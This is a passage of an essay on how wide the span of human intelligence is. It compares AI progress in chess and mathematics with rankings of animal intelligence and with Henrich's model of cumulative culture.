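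Perhaps brains are not made for chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her gaming computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations per second on a machine capable of billions. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, with the best players applying more of the brain's real power to the game. If so, even a weak program can match a weak player, because the weak player is using so little of the brain's power.

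The ImageNet result fits that account well, since people are born with excellent visual abilities and programs needed many years to match an untrained person. Alexander himself gives driving as a counterexample, which also relies on seeing and moving. In 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time at a skill level between the worst human drivers and the best.

Alexander took another possible explanation from driving. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person and doesn't get lost, but it copes badly with ice or an animal running into the road. It may be far better than humans at some parts of the task and far worse at others, so that its overall performance falls between that of a bad driver and a good one. He accepted that this happens but was surprised that the average lands inside the human range so often.

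Alexander was most drawn to the possibility that the human range really is enormous. On his imaginary "Zoological IQ" scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Every human is still far above every chimpanzee, but humans span most of the scale. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score would need another 45 years at the same pace to reach Einstein's. Alexander compared humans to whales, which evolved a way to scale up their bodies and then came to differ from one another by more than the size of an elephant.

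These scores aren't measured in any real unit, so the whale comparison can make a wide range plausible but can't show that it exists. Alexander also raised the uncomfortable possibility that, if evolution increased intelligence this much in so short a time, intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design works, just as engineers can make a hydrogen bomb bigger by adding more hydrogen. He noted that AI didn't scale this easily in 2017, when building a better chess engine took a lot of work.

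### Mathematics since 2021

Language models have since provided a test outside board games. The test is clearest in mathematics, because school exercises, contests and open problems mark different levels of ability.

In October 2021 OpenAI announced in *Solving math word problems* that its system had answered 55 per cent of a set of school problems correctly. A small group of children aged nine to twelve got 60 per cent on the same problems. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had achieved a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores in July 2026, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also had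 perfect scores.

The olympiad is still a contest for teenagers, and professional mathematicians work on much harder problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge worked with the company's AI, Claude, and guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

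*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results, mathematicians and their systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. Finding counterexamples, a narrow skill that suits machines, accounted for only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

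An open problem is one that no human has solved, so these results put AI past the human record on those problems. They don't show how far past it is, or that AI is ahead of humans on every problem. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch counted solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9 per cent.

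The timing of AI's progress in mathematics fits Yudkowsky's drawing much better than the timing in chess does. Researchers had worked on AI for about 65 years before a system came close to schoolchildren's performance on word problems. Five years later, AI had helped to prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years.

The explanation Alexander suggested for driving also accounts for part of that sudden rise. Long before 2021, computers could calculate far better than any person, but they were very poor at reading a problem in ordinary language and choosing an approach. Once language models could do both, performance on whole problems rose quickly. So performance did not climb steadily from the level of a mouse to that of a child over the first 65 years.

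Scores have also risen fast on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) reports a best score of 8 per cent on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools in November 2026. The exam's makers have also issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured 68 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026.

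The rise from 8 per cent makes the improvement in ability look larger than it was. The exam's makers had tried candidate questions on leading models and kept those the models got wrong, which guaranteed a low starting score. The later score was also achieved with tools. No one person has mastered all the exam's subjects, so neither score corresponds to a point in the human range. The exam is good evidence of rapid progress on specialists' questions, but it can't show how long AI took to go from the level of a weak human performer to that of a strong one.

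Yudkowsky's prediction therefore did badly in chess, draughts and Go, where machines spent decades within the human range. It did better on photographs and in mathematics, although machines still took years to cross the human range there. In 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was staying near human level for longer than he had visualised.

### Years and effort

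All these comparisons use calendar time, so they depend on the pace of development. Vinding notes that the computing power available to chess programs grew about a millionfold between their first victories over novices and their defeat of Kasparov. That is about twenty doublings, or forty years at one doubling every two years, which is roughly the historical pace of computer hardware.

Companies can reach a given level of computing power sooner by spending more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years instead of forty. Machines would then cross the range from novice to Kasparov in a quarter of the time, even though the range would span the same increase in computing power.

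Computing is only part of the effort. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared old and new versions of Stockfish in matches and found that computing explained 30 to 50 per cent of the rating gains, and better algorithms explained the rest. Programmers had to think of those algorithms. Growing investment can speed up that work by paying for more researchers and experiments, though not in any fixed proportion to the budget.

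Growing investment also distorts comparisons within a single field. Suppose that spending on some ability doubles every year for seventy years, and that machines enter the human range only in the last five. The human range then accounts for 7 per cent of the time but 97 per cent of the spending, because each year's spending exceeds that of all earlier years combined. Spending on AI mathematics also rose steeply, though not on this exact path, in the years when the models went from school problems to open conjectures.

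The five-year crossing in mathematics is therefore good evidence that machines may go from struggling with schoolwork to surpassing experts in only a few years, but much weaker evidence that the distance between a schoolchild and a great mathematician is small. To measure that distance in development effort, researchers would need to count the computing, labour and experiments that went into each stage, which they have done more carefully for chess than for mathematics.

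## Ranking species and testing the ranking

Yudkowsky ranks animals as well as people in his drawing. Biologists and psychologists have tried several ways of ranking species, and the order depends on the method.

### Rungs and branches

The oldest ranking is the ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*, which goes back to Aristotle and places humans above all other animals. Comparative psychologists, who study how different animals learn and solve problems, still used a version of it in the 1960s. M. E. Bitterman gave learning problems to fish, turtles, pigeons and other animals and described some of the turtles' and pigeons' behaviour as fishlike. He wrote of more advanced behaviour appearing "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

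William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected in 1969 that no such scale exists. Living species are the tips of separate branches, and each has been evolving for as long as the others. As Dewey explains in an online psychology textbook, cats did not descend from rats, nor humans from chimpanzees, so there is no reason to think that a slightly cleverer rat would think like a cat.

We can rank species by a trait even though a chimpanzee isn't an unfinished human, just as we can rank cousins by height even though none of them is another's ancestor. Comparisons among primates suggest that high general intelligence arose separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, a reply to Campbell and Hodos, defends a modified ladder based on levels of complexity. Any such ranking needs something to measure, and biologists have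 most often chosen the brain.

### Four ways to measure a brain

The simplest measure is the brain's share of body weight. Treeshrews rank far above humans, with a brain that is about a tenth of their weight. Small animals do well on this measure because brain weight increases more slowly than body weight as species get larger.

Harry Jerison developed the encephalization quotient (EQ) in the late 1960s to correct for this. It divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected of a mammal its size:

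EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)),

with both masses in grams. A chimpanzee might weigh 50,000 grams and have a 390-gram brain. The formula predicts a brain of 0.12 × 1,357, or 163 grams, so the chimpanzee's EQ is 390/163, or about 2.4. If the same animal fattened up to 60 kilograms, its EQ would fall to 2.1 without any change in its brain. EQ is therefore a measure for comparing species, not individuals.

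Humans have the highest EQ, followed by several dolphins. The order is odd lower down, where gorillas have an EQ of about 1.4, level with the California sea lion and below the red fox at 1.9.

The table gives approximate figures for four species.

| Species | Brain as share of body weight | EQ | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1/40 | 7.4–7.8 | 1,350 g | 16 billion |
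| Chimpanzee | 1/110 | 2.2–2.5 | 390 g | 6–7 billion |
| Elephant | 1/560 | 1.8–2.4 | 4,600 g | 5.6 billion |
| Mouse | 1/40 | 0.5 | 0.4 g | 14 million |

Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports 2007 results from Robert Deaner and colleagues, who tested which of eight brain measures best predicts how primate species perform across a wide range of mental tasks. The size of the whole brain or of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, predicted performance well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* later reported that short-term memory performance in 41 primate species rose with total brain size but had no such relation to EQ.

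*A farewell to EQ* attributes the problem to the exponent in the formula. It uses primate species whose males are much larger than their females, and draws a line through the average male and the average female of each species. If the two sexes are equally intelligent, the line shows how much more brain a larger body needs for the same intelligence. The exponent calculated this way is about 0.27 instead of 2/3. An animal with twice the body mass then needs about 21 per cent more brain to be equally intelligent, whereas Jerison's formula gives 59 per cent more. EQ therefore underrates large animals, which helps explain the gorilla's low score.

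Without any correction for body size, sperm whales come first, with brains of about eight kilograms, and elephants rank well ahead of humans. Deaner thought some correction was probably necessary. He pointed out that men have larger brains than women on average, with no consistent difference in IQ, and said of elephants and whales that "it's hard for us to imagine that they are smarter than we are". The comparison of men and women is evidence against using raw brain size, but the remark about elephants and whales assumes that humans belong at the top, which is something the ranking is meant to test.

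The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted neurons instead of relying on brain size. Her method dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension, so researchers can count the cell nuclei in a small sample and estimate the total. Brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons, because neurons are more densely packed in primates than in most mammals. Most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and its cortex has about a third as many neurons as a human's.

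Ranking species by cortical neuron count seemed to put humans back in first place for a good reason. Herculano-Houzel expected even a very large whale brain to have fewer neurons than its size suggests, perhaps fewer than a gorilla's. But in 2014, researchers estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number.

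Those researchers counted cells in thin slices under a microscope, so some of the difference could come from the method, but only a very large error would put pilot whales below humans. Defenders of brain measures can add other properties that may matter a great deal, such as how densely neurons are packed and how fast they conduct signals, and humans do well on both. But anyone who keeps adding properties until humans come first has used the human position to choose the measure, so they can't use the measure as evidence for that position.

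### The same tasks for apes and toddlers

Researchers can test behaviour instead of inferring intelligence from anatomy. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

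The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, participants had to follow an experimenter's gaze, use a gesture to find food, or solve a problem after watching someone else solve it.

Children and chimpanzees were each correct on about 68 per cent of the physical trials, and orangutans on about 59 per cent. Chimpanzees beat the children at using the stick and at adding quantities, while children did better at judging causes before acting. The children got about 74 per cent right on the social tasks, and both ape species got 33 to 36 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues argued that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on both kinds of task. They concluded that young children have a particular talent for learning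 from other people, which later gives them access to all of their culture's knowledge.

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them, so the tie on physical tasks doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees are nearly equal. Herrmann and colleagues chose children that young to test them before they started school. The result still makes it hard to rank the species on a single scale, because a chimpanzee is level with a toddler or far behind one depending on which tasks count.

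The test battery also separates other species poorly. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, which performed largely on par with the apes. Ravens did about as well as apes on a version of the tasks, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. These animals may be similar in intelligence, or the tasks may be too easy or too few to pick up the differences.

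### Self-control in 36 species

MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave only two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it somewhere else, and had to resist searching the old place. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food and bumping into the side.

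Absolute brain volume predicted success best, ahead of brain size relative to the body. Among primates, species with a more varied diet also did better, but species that live in larger groups did not.

This agrees with Deaner's finding, but the tasks cover only a small part of intelligence. *The comparative science of "self-control"* disputes that the tasks reveal much about how self-control evolved, since self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. To go round a transparent cylinder, an animal only has to stop a movement that would not have earned it a reward.

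Birds also complicate the brain-size result. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these three species do as well as great apes on the cylinder task, though a raven's brain weighs only about 15 grams. Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains* that larger-brained birds do outperform smaller-brained ones, so brain size may be a useful guide to performance among birds and among primates, but not between the two. Bird neurons are smaller and more tightly packed, which would explain this if the number of neurons matters more than their total weight. The review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* still describes the idea that brain size predicts mental ability as "highly controversial".

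### Macphail's challenge

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, in kind or in amount, which would leave nothing to rank. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, explain that he made an exception for humans because only they have language. A fish may fail a test that a rat passes because the fish is less hungry, sees the display badly or finds the response awkward. Macphail argued that nobody had ruled out these factors, which psychologists call contextual variables, well enough to show a difference in intelligence.

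Experiments with pigeons have since given him some support. In one common test, an animal sees a sample shape and then picks the matching shape from two others. An animal that understands matching should succeed immediately with new shapes. Monkeys did, but pigeons at first did not. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes how two changes to the training removed the difference. The pigeons had to peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, which made them attend to it. They also trained with three shapes instead of two. Two shapes can appear in only four arrangements, which a pigeon can memorise, but three can appear in 12. After this training, the pigeons' results with new shapes were indistinguishable from the monkeys'.

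Zentall, in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, is sympathetic to Macphail but admits that his hypothesis may be impossible to refute, since someone can always suggest another contextual variable. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites experiments that are harder to explain this way, in which animals sort images into categories. Monkeys learn faster when a rule about a single feature is enough, but pigeons do not. Hunger or poor eyesight should affect a pigeon's learning with or without such a rule, so neither easily explains why the rule gives it no advantage. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue that work on birds also shows real differences between species.

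Colombo and Scarf themselves accept a difference of degree between monkeys and pigeons. Monkeys grasped matching after training with two shapes and a single response to the sample, while pigeons needed the special arrangements. This difference matters for a species' success because an animal that can learn something only under ideal conditions will learn it less often in the wild, where no one arranges those conditions.

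### Unequal conditions for apes and people

Contextual variables also affect comparisons with humans, sometimes to the humans' disadvantage. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), tested three chimpanzee mothers and their offspring, who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Several numerals appeared on a touchscreen, then white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Ayumu, a young male, did far better than university students when five numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees can have a better memory for numerals than human adults.

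Ayumu had practised a great deal, unlike the students. When other researchers later let two people practise, their accuracy matched his. In another experiment, two students clearly beat him after enough practice. Matsuzawa maintained his claim and, according to The Independent, told a scientific meeting in Boston, "They have a better working memory than us." Chimpanzees have also reportedly got eight numerals right 80 per cent of the time at the same speed, a harder task than the one on which people first matched Ayumu.

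The results from practised humans remove the main evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people. Ayumu's score is still remarkable for an animal that most rankings place far below people, and it is a reason not to assume that a higher-ranked species is better at everything. Such tasks can also easily mix up memory with another ability. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, a later study, reports that the chimpanzees also made more errors on longer sequences when the numerals stayed visible, so memory was only part of the difficulty.

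Tests of social skill usually put apes at a disadvantage. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list nine well-known comparisons of apes and children, including the one by Herrmann and colleagues. In all nine, only the apes were in cages. Unlike most of the apes, the children had also grown up with people who pointed at things and handed them over. In one experiment on pointing, the children did better than the apes on average, but two apes raised by people from an early age did about as well as the children.

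Distance similarly affected a comparison of pointing in infants and apes. About half of the infants pointed at out-of-reach toys less than two metres away without moving closer. None of the ten apes gestured at food six metres away without first getting as close to it as they could. The experimenters attributed the difference to a uniquely human ability to share an understanding with someone else. When Leavens and colleagues tested 166 chimpanzees at distances more like those used with the infants, about half signalled without moving closer.

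This criticism weakens the social half of Herrmann and colleagues' result much more than the physical half. Unequal experience of human gestures is a more specific explanation for a gap on tasks that use those gestures than a general effect of cages and unfamiliar procedures. A general effect is possible, but it would mean that chimpanzees are really ahead of toddlers on physical tasks. The sanctuary apes had close contact with human carers, so they had some experience of human gestures. The gap of about 40 percentage points probably reflects both species and upbringing, but this experiment can't separate their effects.

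### Brain size and extinction

If more intelligence generally led to more success, species near the top of these rankings should be at lower risk of extinction than species further down. Extinction risk is a useful outcome to check because the IUCN assesses it for thousands of species.

Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, compared the brain size, body size, breeding and population density of 474 mammal species. They coded each species' IUCN category from 0 (least concern) to 4 (critically endangered). They then used path analysis, a statistical method that separates a trait's direct effect from its effects through other traits, and accounted for the tendency of closely related species to be alike.

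Mammals with larger brains for their body size were at greater risk. They have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, and both traits are associated with higher risk. Once the analysis accounted for these traits, brain size had no further effect across mammals as a whole. Among the 94 primates, however, larger brains were associated with higher risk even after allowing for slow breeding and sparse populations.

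González-Suárez, quoted in Inside Science, explains that a large brain uses energy that is then unavailable for reproduction. An experiment with guppies supports this: researchers bred some lines for larger brains and others for smaller ones, and the large-brained lines had 19 per cent fewer offspring. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation* reports that small litters are the only clear correlate of a large brain in marsupials. A slow-breeding species can't easily replace the animals that hunters kill. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that slower breeding was linked to higher risk in the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. They found no clear pattern in 40 species threatened only by habitat loss, but 40 may be too few to reveal one.

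Birds seem to do better with large brains. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger-brained birds were less likely to be declining, had lower death rates and settled more successfully when people introduced them to new places. The biologist Daniel Sol said in Live Science's *Big-Brained Mammals at Greatest Risk of Extinction* that a larger brain helps a bird invent new behaviour when conditions change. Larger-brained mammals have fewer young, but birds whose chicks hatch helpless may avoid this because other birds help the mother feed the chicks.

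Large brains may have helped mammals avoid extinction in the past. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate was changing and humans were spreading across the world. At the same body size, the survivors' brains were 83 per cent larger on average. The difference fell to 53 per cent after allowing for the broad group each species belonged to, such as carnivores or primates, and to 14 per cent after allowing for the whole family tree.

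Most of the 83 per cent is therefore a difference between kinds of mammal, and those kinds also differ in other ways. Many of the small-brained victims, such as giant ground sloths and giant relatives of the wombat, lived in South America or Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters. The remaining 14 per cent is better evidence that a larger brain helped. But body size mattered more, and the largest animals were the most likely to die out.

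These results are compatible with those for living mammals. Many of the smaller-brained large mammals went extinct before the IUCN began its lists, so a study of living species can't include them. The threats have changed too. Remembering distant water holes or learning to avoid people with spears might save an animal in a changing climate, but it is less useful against guns and the clearing of whole forests. Against these threats, slow breeding could easily harm a species more than intelligence helps it.

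More recent work on island animals links extinction risk to traits that have little to do with intelligence. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* reports higher risk for larger species of mammals, birds and reptiles. Among the mammals, risk was also higher for species that live in trees or feed high in the food chain.

We therefore can't infer much about a non-human species' chances of survival from its rank unless we also know how fast it breeds, how large it is and what threatens it. Of the 123 rodents in Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues' sample, 117 were in the safest category. A rat has an EQ of about 0.4, less than a third of a gorilla's, yet rats remain widespread after centuries of attempts to exterminate them. Both species of gorilla are critically endangered despite decades of conservation work.

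This is evidence against a rule that each step up in intelligence makes a species more secure. There could still be a threshold at which a small further gain in ability leads to a different kind of outcome, since gorillas may be below it. The comparison also fits the view that humans came to dominate for reasons other than individual intelligence, in which case a gorilla with a somewhat better brain would still depend on human decisions.

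## What separated humans from chimpanzees

Humans may have gained power over other animals by crossing a threshold in how they learn from one another. On this account, that power came late, through language and cumulative culture, which is knowledge and tools that improve because each generation builds on the last.

The dates broadly fit. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Human brain size had changed little for tens of thousands of years before farming, so brain growth can't explain either development.

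Most of the growth in human power came after brains had reached their present size, but a stronger version of the account goes too far in holding that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich cites barbed bone points that people made in Africa 89,000 years ago and a migration that reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago. Chimpanzees have never made such points or left tropical Africa.

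The human brain was still necessary. A child born 50,000 years ago could probably have learned physics in a modern school, and no chimpanzee could. But people needed thousands of generations to build up the knowledge taught in such a school.

### Steps from zero to one

Vinding argues that two of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are abilities that chimpanzees lack entirely. The first is symbolic language, which lets people represent complex ideas and teach them. The second is the ability to build on earlier technology. Many animals use tools, and some shape them, but only humans keep improving on what their ancestors made.

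He thinks neither step can happen again. Physicists can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately. A more intelligent being could predict them slightly better, but it could not repeat the change from having no physics to having some. Our ancestors once harvested no energy beyond what they digested, and people now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A successor could harvest more, but humans already increase the amount they harvest every year.

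Vinding argues that both leaps happened between early and modern humans, as people exchanged ideas and improved each other's tools. He thinks the comparison with apes is misleading because humans' advantage came from networks of brains, not individual ones. On this view, a better brain alone would not give a machine a similar advantage.

Vinding's argument works for the steps he names, but it can't rule out steps that nobody has thought of. His list includes external memory, such as books, which people acquired long after they could speak. Someone living before writing could have thought speech was the only great step and expected only improvements to it afterwards.

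Chimpanzees also learn from one another, which raises the question of why they did not accumulate culture as humans did. Henrich cites work by Carel van Schaik and colleagues, who found that orangutan and chimpanzee groups had more cultural habits when their members had more chances to mix beyond close kin. If apes already have some culture, the difference between them and humans may have begun as one of degree.

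### Henrich's model

Henrich's model shows how a difference of degree in copying could determine whether tools accumulate at all. Suppose N people make fishing nets with varying skill, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best maker. Copying is hard, so most learners end up worse than the best maker. A few may end up better, through luck, a useful mistake or an experiment, and the following generation copies the best of them.

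Two numbers describe the copying. The loss, a, is how far the most common result falls below the expert's skill. The spread, b, is how widely the learners' results vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good copies. Average skill then changes in each generation by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N),

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N.

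In the formula, the best of N makers is ahead of the average by b × ln N, so a larger group has a better expert to copy. The average copy falls short of the expert by a − 0.577b, which is less than a because the few very good copies pull the average up. Skill grows if the expert's lead is larger than this average shortfall. A wide spread helps because learners who make very different mistakes are more likely to find an improvement by accident.

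The table works this out for 60 learners and a spread of 1.

| | a = 5 | a = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's lead over the average maker | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| Average copy's shortfall from the expert | 4.42 | 3.92 |
| Change in average skill per generation | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| Learners needed to keep the skill from declining | about 83 | about 51 |

A ten per cent fall in the copying loss reverses the direction of change. The chance that any one learner surpasses the expert rises only from about one in 150 to about one in 90. Yet after 20 generations the average net maker is 6.6 units worse with the original loss and 3.4 units better with the reduced loss.

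The reversal happens only near the threshold. With 1,000 learners, skill grows in both cases, by 2.5 and 3.0 units a generation, and with ten learners it declines in both. The ten per cent change is also in copying loss, not in intelligence. Henrich had no measured values of a or b for any real craft, and hoped that experimental archaeologists would estimate them.

The threshold has a less dramatic effect on a whole toolkit than on nets alone, because real groups have many techniques, some much harder to copy than others. A group of 60 can keep any technique for which a/b is below 4.67. If everyone's copying loss fell by ten per cent, the group could also keep techniques whose ratio had been between 4.67 and 5.19. Those techniques would go from decline to growth, but the group would gain no others. A large jump would need techniques that support one another. For example, better nets might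 feed more people, and more people can keep harder techniques.

### Toolkits and a rolling wheel

Henrich assumed that all human groups have the same mental abilities, and he used the model to explain why their technology differs. His main case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing spears and sewn canoes.

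Some of the difference seems to come from lost techniques. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and later none. Stone tools meanwhile became somewhat finer. We would expect this pattern if isolation reduced the number of learners. In the model, when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, techniques with a ratio between about 7.5 and 8.9 go from improving to declining, while easier ones keep improving.

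Henrich argues that the missing tools would have been useful to the Tasmanians even in a cold maritime climate. He compares them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similar or harsher climate and also hunted seals and birds. The Fuegians made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. Unlike the Tasmanians, they had kept some contact with larger populations on the mainland.

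*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island populations around the time of early European contact. The number of tool types ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, which had about 275,000 people. Kline and Boyd also counted the parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit and a crab trap with a baited lever as 16. Islands with small populations had simpler tools. Kline and Boyd concluded that populations with similar mental abilities may leave very different archaeological records, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring ability from results.

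An experiment with French university students tested whether technology can improve without its makers understanding it better. The students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and passed the last two, with their results, to the next student in the chain. The average speed on the final attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, where the maximum possible was 154. To test their understanding, each student also predicted which wheel would roll faster in each of ten pairs. The first and fifth students both averaged about 4.5 correct answers.

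In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster. The distance of the weights from the axle and the position of the wheel's centre of mass both matter, but many theories covered only one of them. Students who inherited such a theory understood that factor better and the other one worse.

Intelligence still contributed to these results, since the students had good intuitions about where to try placing the weights. A wheel is also easy to adjust and quick to time, so trial and error works well on it, but nobody could have developed a nuclear reactor by making small changes to a campfire.

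### Objections to the model

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both Henrich's assumptions and his evidence. They argue that children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert. In their simulations, population size had no effect on skill when everyone copied a parent, or when everyone copied the most common technique. A group that loses its best teachers can also practise more.

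Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people usually learn first from their parents and later from someone more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Henrich's original paper had already allowed for a mixture of the two. If learners copy the best maker a fifth of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula is multiplied by 0.2. A group of 60 then loses 0.07 units a generation or gains 0.03, so change is five times slower, but the threshold stays the same. This is a good answer as long as people sometimes recognise and copy success outside the family.

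The objection about Tasmania is harder to answer. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Under the model, a shrinking group should lose its hardest techniques first, but Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and bark canoes, which take more skill. Even the loss of fishing is uncertain, since the fish bones at early sites may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich and colleagues deferred the Tasmanian case to a separate paper and pointed to other evidence.

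That evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation, and only two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported an effect of population size. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, theother favourable study, which Collard himself had worked on, found that larger farming and herding groups had more tools and more tool parts. Four of the remaining six linked complex toolkits only to environmental risk, such as an unreliable food supply. Larger societies also have more specialists, who can practise a craft for longer, so even the two favourable studies may have detected an effect of specialisation.

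Henrich and colleagues object that most of these studies used census figures, whereas the model's N is the number of people who share information. A band of 500 that regularly meets its neighbours therefore has an N much larger than 500. The objection is correct about what the model predicts, but testing the model fairly then requires measuring contact between groups, which is hard to do for societies that no longer exist.

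The result also depends on how complexity is defined. When Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) defined it by how much the parts of a tool depend on one another, in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, population size mattered much less. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific data support the model.

Laboratory results conflict too. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite for paper planes. Planes flew further over successive generations when people could study one earlier plane, and also when people worked alone. They did not improve when people could study two or four earlier planes, even though those people had better planes to copy. They may have had too much to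 remember.

Population size is therefore a doubtful explanation for any particular toolkit. But most of these objections concern N, and the comparison between humans and chimpanzees depends more on a. If chimpanzees copy so badly that their inventions fade as fast as they appear, their tools will not accumulate in any group of realistic size. The tests in which toddlers far outscored apes on social tasks suggest a difference of this kind, though the apes' upbringing probably exaggerated it.

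### What evolution was selecting for

The human case has become a standard example in arguments about how suddenly AI might surpass people. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treats it as evidence that modest improvements to a brain can bring vast returns. Natural selection is slow and has no foresight, and it worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of mammals. If each improvement to our ancestors' brains had been far harder to find than the last, progress should have slowed. He sees no sign of such a slowdown, though he admits the pace is hard to measure.

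Yudkowsky also argues from energy use. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 per cent, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy for something else. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that better brain design made additional brain tissue more valuable.

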